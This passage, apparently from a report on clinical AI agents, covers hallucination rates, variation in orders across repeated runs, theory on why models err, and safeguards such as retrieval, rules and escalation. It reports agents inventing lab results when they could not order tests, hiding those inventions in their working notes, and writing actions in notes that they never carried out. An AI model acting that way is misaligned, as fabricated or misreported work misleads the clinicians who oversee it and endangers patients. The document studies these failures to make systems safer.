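Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon's rate also varied with reasoning effort, from 4% at medium to 11% at high.

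Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. For example, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, an older model from spring 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. Its wrong answers were therefore 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

The most accurate model on the current test, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of questions right, so Astra must fail to answer at least 21% correctly. If 59% of those are wrong answers, Astra is wrong on at least 12% of all questions. Argon can't be wrong on more than about 4% of all questions, even if it gets very few right. Astra is therefore wrong more often than Argon, but this arithmetic doesn't establish a gap as large as the one between 4% and 59%.

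A model can also look worse on this measure while making fewer mistakes. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 40%. Another answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, for a rate of 60%. A clinic that wants fewer wrong answers would prefer the second model, but a clinic with doctors ready to take over whenever the system declines might care more about how often it declines when it can't answer correctly.

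Comparisons over time are also risky. On its earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on the new set doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. Published figures for GPT-6 Astra also ranged from 2% to 51% in the same month, because OpenAI reported a much lower rate than Artificial Analysis did. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% within hours.

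None of these figures is a clinical error rate, because the questions test what a model knows and are not patient cases. A clinical agent that renews lisinopril should read the dose from the chart, so knowing obscure facts matters less than copying the right number and noticing when it is missing. The guessing rate also leaves out most omissions. Artificial Analysis noted that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a separate test about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

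### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Error rates for notes and answers are a poor guide to error rates for actions. Many sentences in a clinical note would never lead to an order, so a mistake in one of them might have no effect on care. A lisinopril renewal depends on a few items, such as the drug, the dose, the kidney and potassium results and whether the patient is pregnant, but an error in any one of them can make the prescription unsafe. It is therefore more useful to measure errors per request handled, counting both the orders the system wrongly placed and those it failed to place, such as an overdue potassium test.

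The experiments with agents suggest that a reviewer could easily miss some errors. A chatbot's false statement to a patient appears in its answer, but if an agent invents a normal potassium result and then renews the drug, the false result may appear only in its working notes. The prescription itself can still list the right drug and dose. Liu and colleagues could count such inventions because they read the reasoning as well as the dialogue, but a clinic that checks only finished prescriptions would miss them.

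This makes an agent's response to missing information especially important. Artificial Analysis' measure separates models that decline to answer when they lack the information from models that guess, but a low rate of guessing on factual questions doesn't guarantee that a model will stop when a blood test is missing from the chart.

Bedi and colleagues' diagnosis agent made up results after trying to order tests that it wasn't allowed to order. Permission to order them might have prevented some of these inventions by giving the agent real results, though it might also have ordered tests that the patient didn't need. Bedi and colleagues didn't test this. A hospital could also keep the restriction and have the agent hand the case to a doctor whenever a result is missing, but the agent would have to recognise that the result is missing.

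## Does a clinical agent take the same action when the same case is repeated?

Most tests of clinical agents run each task once, so they can show whether an agent placed the right order but not whether it would place the same order again. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no earlier study that compared a clinical agent's orders across identical runs. They made that comparison in September 2026 using a test called MedAgentBench.

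### How MedAgentBench works

Jiang, Black and colleagues released MedAgentBench in 2025 to test agents that work inside a health record. It has 300 tasks in ten families. In one family the agent averages a patient's recent readings, and in another it checks a potassium level and orders a supplement and a follow-up blood test if the level is low. The tasks run on a simulated record system containing de-identified data from real patients. An agent can request data from the system, send a write request (such as a drug order) or declare that it has finished.

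Jiang and colleagues give each agent one scored attempt at each task because a single wrong action can have serious consequences in a clinic. Bellibatlu and colleagues see the same risk as a reason to repeat tasks, since one attempt can't show whether a wrong action would recur.

The software checks that a write request is in a readable format and replies that the action succeeded, but it never changes the record. The agent therefore gets the same confirmation whether a real record system would accept the order or refuse it. Jiang and colleagues designed it this way because the system takes around 90 seconds to start, so resetting it after every change would be slow. A grading program then judges the agent from the transcript.

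### The same task, five times

Bellibatlu and colleagues took ten tasks from each of the five families that can involve a write request. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model ran at a temperature of 0.05, where it nearly always selects the most probable token, and at 0.7, where its selection is more random. They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with identical inputs for each combination of model and temperature, for a total of 1,000 runs.

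The team counted every write request as an order, even one that only records a blood pressure. A task shows order-set divergence if at least two of its five runs produced different sets of orders, where two orders match only if they have the same content and the same destination in the record system. It shows an omission split if at least one run placed an order and at least one placed none. It shows clinical-content divergence if two runs both placed orders but differed in something medically meaningful, such as the drug, the dose, the test or the recorded value.

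Suppose an agent handles the lisinopril request five times. It orders 10 mg in three runs, 20 mg in one and nothing in the last. This task counts under all three measures. If the agent had also ordered 10 mg in the last run, the task would not count as an omission split but would still count under the other two measures.

The results below cover only tasks in which at least one run produced an order, because the others have no orders to compare.

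| Model and temperature | Tasks with any order | Order-set divergence | Omission split | Clinical-content divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 |

With the larger model at temperature 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks. In 26 of them the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it changed a code, a recorded value or a dose. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. On one run it filed the whole reading under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. On another it filed 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and on a third it filed 77 under the diastolic code.

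In three of the five families, the agent should order something only under certain conditions, so an omission split can mean that some runs placed an unnecessary order, rather than that others missed a necessary one.

Many of the differences between runs were mechanical. Some runs sent an order to the wrong address in the record system. In a test, a working copy of the system created the order when the request went to the right address and refused an identical request sent to the wrong one. MedAgentBench would have reported success for both. In the 26 tasks where some runs placed an order and others did not, 72 runs placed none, and 61 of those ended with the agent declaring that it had finished.

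The benchmark's score did not reflect much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed even though the orders differed. A developer who looked only at the score would not see that the agent was failing in several ways, which might need different repairs.

Almost all of these hidden differences were between failed runs. Only two tasks in the study passed all five runs with orders that differed, and those orders differed in the wording of a label attached to the same procedure code. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways when a case is repeated. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether successful runs also vary would require stronger models.

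The counts also depend on the number of runs. If an agent omits an order on one run in ten, about 41% of tasks will have some runs that omit it and some that include it over five runs, and about 65% will over ten. The team therefore also reported the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which in this example is 18% regardless of the number of runs. Llama's orders disagreed in 33% of pairs at the lower temperature and 78% at the higher one, and Qwen's in 8% and 29%.

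None of these rates carries over to leading models. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the team ran them in a compressed form that fits on one consumer graphics card, as a hospital might if it couldn't send patient data to an outside company. Compression doesn't fully explain the divergence, because when the team reran Qwen at a temperature of 0.7 with half as much compression, its orders still diverged in 12 of 22 tasks, compared with 10 of 20 before. The agent stopped sending orders to the wrong address but omitted them more often. The 50 tasks also come from only five families, one of which accounted for Qwen's entire increase in divergence at the higher temperature. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a frontier model might show none of this.

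### What 90% success means over five runs

For stronger models, researchers have mostly measured how often an agent completes the same task on every one of several runs. The average success rate alone isn't enough to predict this figure.

The two systems in the earlier example each handle 90% of renewals correctly, but the first makes random errors and the second fails every time for patients with kidney disease and never for anyone else. If a tester runs each request five times, all five runs will succeed for only 59% of requests with the first system (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) but for 90% with the second. Two runs per request are enough to distinguish the systems if the tester uses enough requests, because both runs will succeed for 81% of requests with the first system and 90% with the second.

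In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) places real agents somewhere between these two extremes. Outside medicine, an agent's chance of success seems to vary a lot from one task to the next. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

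### Repeated runs of stronger models

Agents built on better models and tools do much better on MedAgentBench itself. The best agent in the original study completed 69.67% of tasks. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues raised this to 91% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and to 98% after giving the agent a memory of past mistakes. They also gave the agent ready-made tools for placing orders, so it no longer had to write each request from scratch, which probably removes many of the mechanical failures that Bellibatlu and colleagues saw. But Chen's team also scored only one attempt per task, so the 98% doesn't measure how consistently the agent acts when a task is repeated.

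Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *FHIR-AgentEval*, tested agents on 43 tasks involving appointments and genetic tests. Their record system carries out each write request and can be reset afterwards, so they could check what the agent had changed. They ran each task three times but, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, compared only whether the runs succeeded, not what the orders contained.

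The most informative clinical results on repeated success come from *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 12 models three times on each of 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. The tasks required an average of 27 tool calls, such as searching for laboratory results or ordering a drug, and the record system carried out the orders.

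GPT-5.5, the best of the 12, completed 46.3% of tasks on an average run but only 28.0% in all three runs. The second figure would have been about 10% (0.463³ ≈ 0.10) if every task had had the same chance of success, and 46.3% if GPT-5.5 had completed each task either always or never. The actual result is about halfway between, so GPT-5.5 completed some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

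In the two models that Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues examined closely, the most common reason an agent failed to carry out an action was that it wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. A clinician who read only the note could reasonably assume that the patient's test had been ordered.

Two models can also be equally capable of a set of tasks but differ in how reliably they complete them. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents outside medicine by giving them vague or incomplete instructions. In one set of its tasks, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each completed 49.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs. GPT-Sol completed 25.5% in all three runs, while GLM-5.3 completed 31.3%. This fits the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable.

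Individual answers can also change between runs without showing in the average score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSeekAgent*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on 1,800 questions. For each one, the agent had to search a hospital patient's record for evidence and predict what would happen next, such as which drug the patient would receive. Its average score stayed between 59.3 and 59.6 out of 100, but it gave the same set of answers on all five runs for only 70.8% of questions. These were predictions, often with several plausible answers, so a change is less worrying than a change in a prescribed dose.

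Evidence on the newest models is thinner. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 healthcare tasks, giving each agent one scored attempt per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 57.3%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 50.7%. None of these studies compared the orders a leading model places when it repeats the same case.

### Twenty steps at 99%

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). It would complete the 27 tool calls of an average PhysicianBench task without an error about 76% of the time, and a 69-step task just under half the time. To finish 99% of 20-step runs without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

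This calculation assumes that each step has the same 99% chance, regardless of the patient or how the rest of the run is going. That assumption may not hold, and the result could then be too high or too low.

Errors may cluster in difficult cases. Suppose an agent gets each step right only 80% of the time for the 5% of patients with confusing charts, and every time for everyone else. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but about 95% of runs now finish without an error. Almost every run for the patients with confusing charts contains at least one error.

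An agent may also correct its own mistakes. If it made a mistake on 1% of steps and fixed half of those mistakes, about 90% of 20-step runs would end without an uncorrected error (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). It is unclear how often agents correct their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Claude to read the records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something such as a search result had contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which an agent corrected its error and succeeded.

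An early error that spreads to later steps makes a failed run worse, but it doesn't change the 82%, because a run with an error at step 3 already isn't error-free.

Finally, individual steps can get harder when they are part of a longer task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that accuracy on the first steps fell when the task asked for twice as many steps, even though those first steps were the same in both versions. The steps came from an artificial exercise, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to clinical work. But the result is a reason to doubt that an agent with 99% accuracy on short tasks would stay that accurate over 20 steps.

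Success rates on tasks of different lengths don't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the work would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao proves that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same pattern of success rates. Telling these explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same task, with checks partway through.

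### Where the variation comes from

In the experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the variation came from sampling. When they set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time, 20 identical requests always produced 20 identical replies. With sampling on, 20 identical requests produced 14 to 20 different replies to open-ended questions, such as which treatment to choose. Sampling matters less when a question has only one natural answer. When asked only to copy a laboratory value from a note, one model produced a single version and the other produced three.

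Runs of the same task usually diverged early. With Llama at temperature 0.7, the five runs of every task already differed at the agent's first turn, before it had received any data from the record.

Even without sampling, a model's output can vary because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that fixing the seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, doesn't always make a model's output repeatable, even at a temperature of zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs" or "butter", depending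 on the rounding.

Because the sequence also depends on how a server groups users' requests (batching), Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their temperature-zero test with other requests running at the same time. In 4 of the 12 combinations of model, question and seed setting, the 20 replies were no longer identical. In the case they describe, which asked for the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, the replies named the same action in different words. The copied laboratory value never changed. The test covered only single replies, so it doesn't show whether such small differences would lead to different orders over a long task.

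An agent's actions can also vary with the wording of its instructions, which identical reruns can't reveal. Sometimes the instruction is incomplete. One MedAgentBench task tells the agent to order a new HbA1c test, which is used to monitor diabetes, if the last result is more than a year old, but doesn't cover patients who have never had the test. Chen and colleagues found that their agent ordered the test in some of these cases and not in others. A new member of staff might also be unsure what to do, but could ask.

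Model updates add variation over longer periods. Wu and colleagues used commercial models through the providers' online services and warn that the providers may change the model versions. They plan to release the raw output of every run so that other researchers can check the results without rerunning the models. Stored output wouldn't help a clinic, which needs to know how the new version behaves.

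### Repeatable but wrong

In the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, one family of ten tasks asks the agent to record a measurement. At temperature 0.05, Qwen and Llama both had perfect consistency scores on these tasks, because neither model's orders varied across the five runs of any task. But Qwen passed all 50 runs and Llama failed all 50.

At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's orders varied in all ten tasks, and it passed 28% of the runs. Lowering the temperature to make Llama steadier would have removed all of its correct results on these tasks.

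## Can hallucination and instability be removed, or only contained?

Turning off sampling can remove one form of instability, but a stable model can still be consistently wrong, as Llama was in its failed runs. Whether hallucination can be removed is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have published seemingly contradictory proofs about it.

### The proof that every model must err

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that turns one piece of text into another, and the truth as a function that gives a single correct output for every input. It defines a model as hallucinating if there is always some input it gets wrong, however long it is trained.

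The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If the models and all possible inputs are numbered, the truth can be defined so that the correct output for input 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct output for input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. Making a model bigger doesn't help, because the bigger model is also on the list. For similar reasons, no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own answers.

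In this proof, Xu and colleagues construct a set of correct answers that the models must fail to match. The theorem shows that such a set exists, but not that the correct doses of lisinopril are an example of one. It also assumes a general problem solver trained only on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem no longer applies once a system can consult an outside source of knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They still conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as rules, knowledge bases and human control.

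A model can also fail on infinitely many inputs and still almost never fail in use. For example, a model that failed on every message longer than a million characters, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many inputs, but no patient would ever send one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that developers can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as they like, given suitable algorithms, enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. This result is also about what is possible in principle, and it doesn't give an error rate for any real model.

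### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look for the cause of hallucination in how developers train and grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, the relationship is:

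rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned one can't work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. Similarly, a model can't work out from its general training whether a particular patient currently takes 10 mg or 20 mg of a drug, so it has to read the record.

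Later training could get the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". The researchers suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. With a confidence target of 90%, for instance, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0. At 80% confidence, answering loses an average of one point (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so the model should abstain. At 95%, answering gains an average of half a point, so it should answer.

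Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate, and limit their own result to models that have had only pretraining. They describe a simple system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack an answer, from 4% to 59% on Artificial Analysis' test, so developers probably have a good deal of control over this.

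Neither the inevitability theorem nor the account of guessing gives an error rate for lisinopril renewals. That task involves a short list of drugs and doses, the patient's own dose is in the record, and the system can pass anything unusual to a clinician. The theory also explains little about the other faults. A renewal without the overdue potassium test contains no false statement. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover variation between runs, because their models give the same output every time.

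### Retrieval, rules and a short list of actions

Nobody has yet built a general model free of hallucination and instability, so developers put safeguards around existing models. The most studied is retrieval, in which software finds relevant text in a trusted source, such as a guideline or the patient's record, and gives it to the model before it answers.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies from before May 2025, 18 of which covered retrieval. Retrieval reportedly cut hallucinations by 30–50%. At that rate, a system that hallucinated in 10% of its answers would still do so in 5–7% of them. Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of the studies as high quality, and they found that methods and measures differed too much across the 44 studies to combine the results into a single estimate.

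Retrieval mainly reduces invented facts, but it can introduce errors from the source. If a doctor has cut the dose to 10 mg and the medication list still says 20 mg, the system may retrieve the outdated dose, and the reader may trust it more because it comes with a reference. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, warn that citations can make an answer look evidence-based even when it leaves out relevant opposing evidence. Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from guessing when the search finds nothing useful. It does little for instability, since the model still samples its answer and two wordings of the same request may bring up different documents.

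Fixed rules are ordinary software that runs outside the model. One rule might block any renewal whose dose differs from the one in the record. Another might block lisinopril for anyone whose last potassium test is more than a year old. These rules catch wrong doses and some omissions. They also reduce instability in what reaches the pharmacy, because a rule always gives the same result for the same data.

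A rule can't catch a problem that its writers didn't foresee or that is missing from the data it checks. If a patient mentions a pregnancy in a message but nobody has entered it in the record, a rule that checks only the record won't block the renewal. The language model could fill in a pregnancy field from the message, but if it hallucinated a "no", the rule still wouldn't block the renewal. Rules also block some safe renewals, which adds work and delay. Their benefit is hard to quantify. Xu and colleagues think programmed rules could be effective but call their use at scale an open problem, and fixed rules are not among the seven types of safeguard in Basu and Huynh's review.

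A short list of permitted actions limits the harm a false statement can do, though it doesn't make the model more truthful. A system that can only renew a drug at the recorded dose or pass the request to a clinician can't prescribe 40 mg to someone whose record says 10 mg, whatever the model writes. The system can still be unstable, but only by renewing the drug on one run and passing the same request to a clinician on another. Xu and colleagues also propose the reverse, a list of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate.

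Tight limits can backfire if the agent has no acceptable way to stop, as when Bedi and colleagues' diagnosis agent made up the results of tests it couldn't order. The permitted actions therefore have to include handing the case to a clinician.

### Checking the findings that matter most

A clinic can concentrate on verifying the few items in an agent's writing that could make a prescription unsafe, rather than every sentence. Software can compare any numbers among those items with the patient's record. A diagnosis is harder to verify because it is a judgment, and the record may have no entry to compare it with.

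Using a second model as the checker has had mixed results, and the checker may share the first model's blind spots. Basu and Huynh report reductions of 20–35% for methods in which models review their own output. But in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) gave their diagnostic agent a critic, a second model that looked for weaknesses in its reasoning. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it.

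Giving the checker clinical guidelines seems to help. In Zhang, Seedat and colleagues' *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026), a checking model rates each step of an agent's work against guidelines for the diagnosis the agent reached. The software adds up the ratings and uses past cases with known answers to convert the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right. The ratings did not reliably separate right diagnoses from wrong ones when the checking model had no guidelines. With guidelines and extra checks on uncertain cases, the method achieved an AUROC above 0.94, which means a randomly chosen correct case had more than a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 50%.

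Guidelines can also help a checker notice omissions, because they list the findings a doctor would expect. But the method has been tested on only three diseases, and it can't catch mistakes about topics the guidelines don't cover.

### Escalation when confidence is low

Some errors will get past all of these safeguards. Escalation is meant to send as many of them as possible to a clinician. The system estimates how likely it is to be right, acts if the estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise hands the case over.

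In a hypothetical example, a system receives 1,000 renewal requests and would get 50 of them wrong if it handled them all. It acts on the 700 it is surest of and makes 7 errors. It defers the other 300 to clinicians, along with its proposals, 43 of which are wrong. The model has not improved, but the error rate among the requests it handles alone is 1% instead of 5%, while about one in seven of the proposals the clinicians receive is wrong.

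All of this depends on calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the clinic lets the system act whenever it is at least 98% confident. The table, whose numbers are also invented, shows what could happen to the same 1,000 requests with three different sets of confidence scores.

| Confidence scores | Handled alone | Errors among these | Deferred | Errors among these |
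|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 700 | 7 (1.0%) | 300 | 43 |
| Too high, but in the right order | 950 | 40 (4.2%) | 50 | 10 |
| Unrelated to correctness | 700 | 35 (5.0%) | 300 | 15 |

If the scores are too high but still in the right order, the clinic can fix the problem by raising the threshold. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, no threshold will help, and the clinic may not notice because it sees 300 deferred requests, just as it would with a well-calibrated system. It would have to check some of the other 700 to tell the difference.

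A system can get its confidence scores by asking the model how sure it is, using the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, or running the case several times and checking whether the answers agree. Token probabilities are often well calibrated after pretraining. But as Kalai and Vempala noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the later training that reduces hallucination tends to make calibration worse, which could make the model's confidence less useful.

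*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence and token probabilities on agents that handled customer service for a retailer and a telecom company. The AUROC for predicting whether the agent would succeed ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, often little better than chance. The models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, are no longer current, and the tasks were not medical. Oh and colleagues regard repeated runs as too expensive for long tasks, but that method has produced the most encouraging clinical result.

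### An agent that handles half the cases

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues built a diagnostic agent that runs entirely on computers under a hospital's control. This keeps patient data inside the hospital and prevents vendors from changing the model without warning. The best of the four local models they compared reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the cloud-based GPT-5.2.

The main test of reliability used a local model called GLM-4.5-Air and 551 cases from one US hospital's records. Each patient had one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a urinary tract infection. One agent played the patient. Another played the doctor, who could ask questions and request examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and had 10 turns to reach a diagnosis. The team ran every case five times and scored how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. Cases that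 scored at least 0.90 went to the agent alone, and the rest went to a clinician.

The agent was right in 499 of the 551 cases. It would have handled 272 alone, with 3 errors, for an accuracy of 98.9%. The 279 deferred cases included the other 49 errors and 230 correct diagnoses, so a clinician would have reviewed almost five right answers for every wrong one. With a sample of only 272, the true error rate for cases the agent would handle alone could still be as high as about 3%.

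Agreement between runs had an AUROC of 0.86, versus 0.75 for token probability. The difference mattered most when information was missing. In one test, researchers withheld the medical history from the agent playing the patient, which then made up symptoms. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement between runs also fell sharply. Token probability changed much less, and in the pneumonia cases it rose while accuracy fell.

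Instability is therefore useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. A hospital that forced every run to be identical would lose that warning. But five runs per case use about five times as much computing as one. At the same threshold, three runs per case would have let 7 errors through, and ten runs only 1.

Repeated runs can't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time. For one patient with high blood calcium, the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. Some apparent errors were problems with the records. In another case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, which matched the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the official answer was diverticulitis.

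The method did less well on 990 harder cases from published reports. Even at the best threshold the team tried, the agent handled only 32.0% of the cases itself and got about one in ten of those wrong. The right threshold also depended on the model, the temperature, the number of runs and the software that compared the diagnoses, so a hospital would have to set its own and test it on new cases. It would also need to check accuracy separately by age, because the agent was less accurate for older people. The study was a simulation with past records.

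### Ignorance and ambiguity

Many prescribers regard escalation as a minimum requirement. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three quarters of them physicians. The survey described a calibrated system that stops and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence is too low. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without such a mechanism. The paper's abstract omits this proportion and reads as if prescribers in general had said this.

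The clinicians who gave that answer might not accept AI prescribing even with the mechanism in place. Support for letting AI prescribe without a clinician's approval was 5% or less for new prescriptions of any kind and highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, so other prescribers may feel differently.

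The clinicians also rated the safety of two systems on a five-point scale, from much worse to much better than a system with no escalation. Calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so they judged escalation with unreliable confidence scores to be less safe than none. That view is defensible, because people may check a system less if they expect it to flag uncertain cases.

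LaRocco and colleagues also argue that a system should show why it is unsure. Its training data may include too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty), or the evidence may support more than one choice (aleatoric uncertainty). If a patient's blood pressure is slightly high on 10 mg of lisinopril, one good doctor might raise the dose and another might wait a month. More training data could reduce a model's uncertainty about a rare kidney disease, but it wouldn't settle that disagreement between doctors.

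The clinician needs a different message in each situation. For an ambiguous case, 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the competing options, and 15.3% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. When the model lacked relevant experience, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues favor withholding the recommendation when the model lacks experience, because clinicians tend to defer to an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong.

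Disagreement between runs doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues describe a patient with a urinary tract infection whose urine test was missing from the record, and another with early appendicitis whose scan looked normal. The agent's diagnoses became less consistent in both cases, but the first needed a test result, while the second was hard for anyone to diagnose. A model can also lack the relevant knowledge and still answer consistently, as in the case of the overactive parathyroid gland, and then it wouldn't escalate.

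### Reliable enough for one task

A system can be reliable enough for a particular task even though its model is unreliable in general. This is most plausible when something other than the model can establish the facts that matter for safety. For a lisinopril renewal, the model might only have to decide whether the patient's message is a simple request for more tablets. Ordinary software would copy the drug and dose from the record, check the dates and results of the blood tests, and send anything unusual to a clinician. If the same model invented an appendectomy in a discharge summary, that error wouldn't affect the renewal.

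The model could still misread the message. A patient might write, "I've run out of lisinopril, but I stopped taking it last month because of the cough." A system that responds only to the first half would renew a drug the patient no longer takes. But a clinic can measure how often this happens by running the system on a few thousand old messages and comparing its decisions with a clinician's, which it could not do for every question people might ask a general-purpose model.

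Diagnostic errors are much harder to contain this way, because no rule or record entry can settle most diagnoses. Safety therefore depends heavily on the confidence scores, which worked far better for seven common conditions than for the published case reports. LaRocco and colleagues think proper safeguards would leave little real autonomy, because a system that defers whenever it is unsure and exposes its reasoning is close to a supervised assistant. But how much autonomy remains depends on how many cases the system defers, and the on-premise agent would still have handled about half of its cases alone.

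Basu and Huynh found few studies that had tested safeguards prospectively in real clinical settings.

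## Are patients safer if a clinician approves every decision?

Prospective review is a safeguard in which a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect. For a lisinopril renewal, the clinician should open the chart, compare the dose, check the kidney and potassium results, and approve, correct or reject the prescription. A person can notice problems that no rule was written to catch, such as a pregnancy the patient mentions halfway through a message.

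Approval makes patients safer only if clinicians correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce. They can also approve decisions too quickly to change any of them. In some experiments, clinicians who had an AI's advice did worse than the AI alone.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

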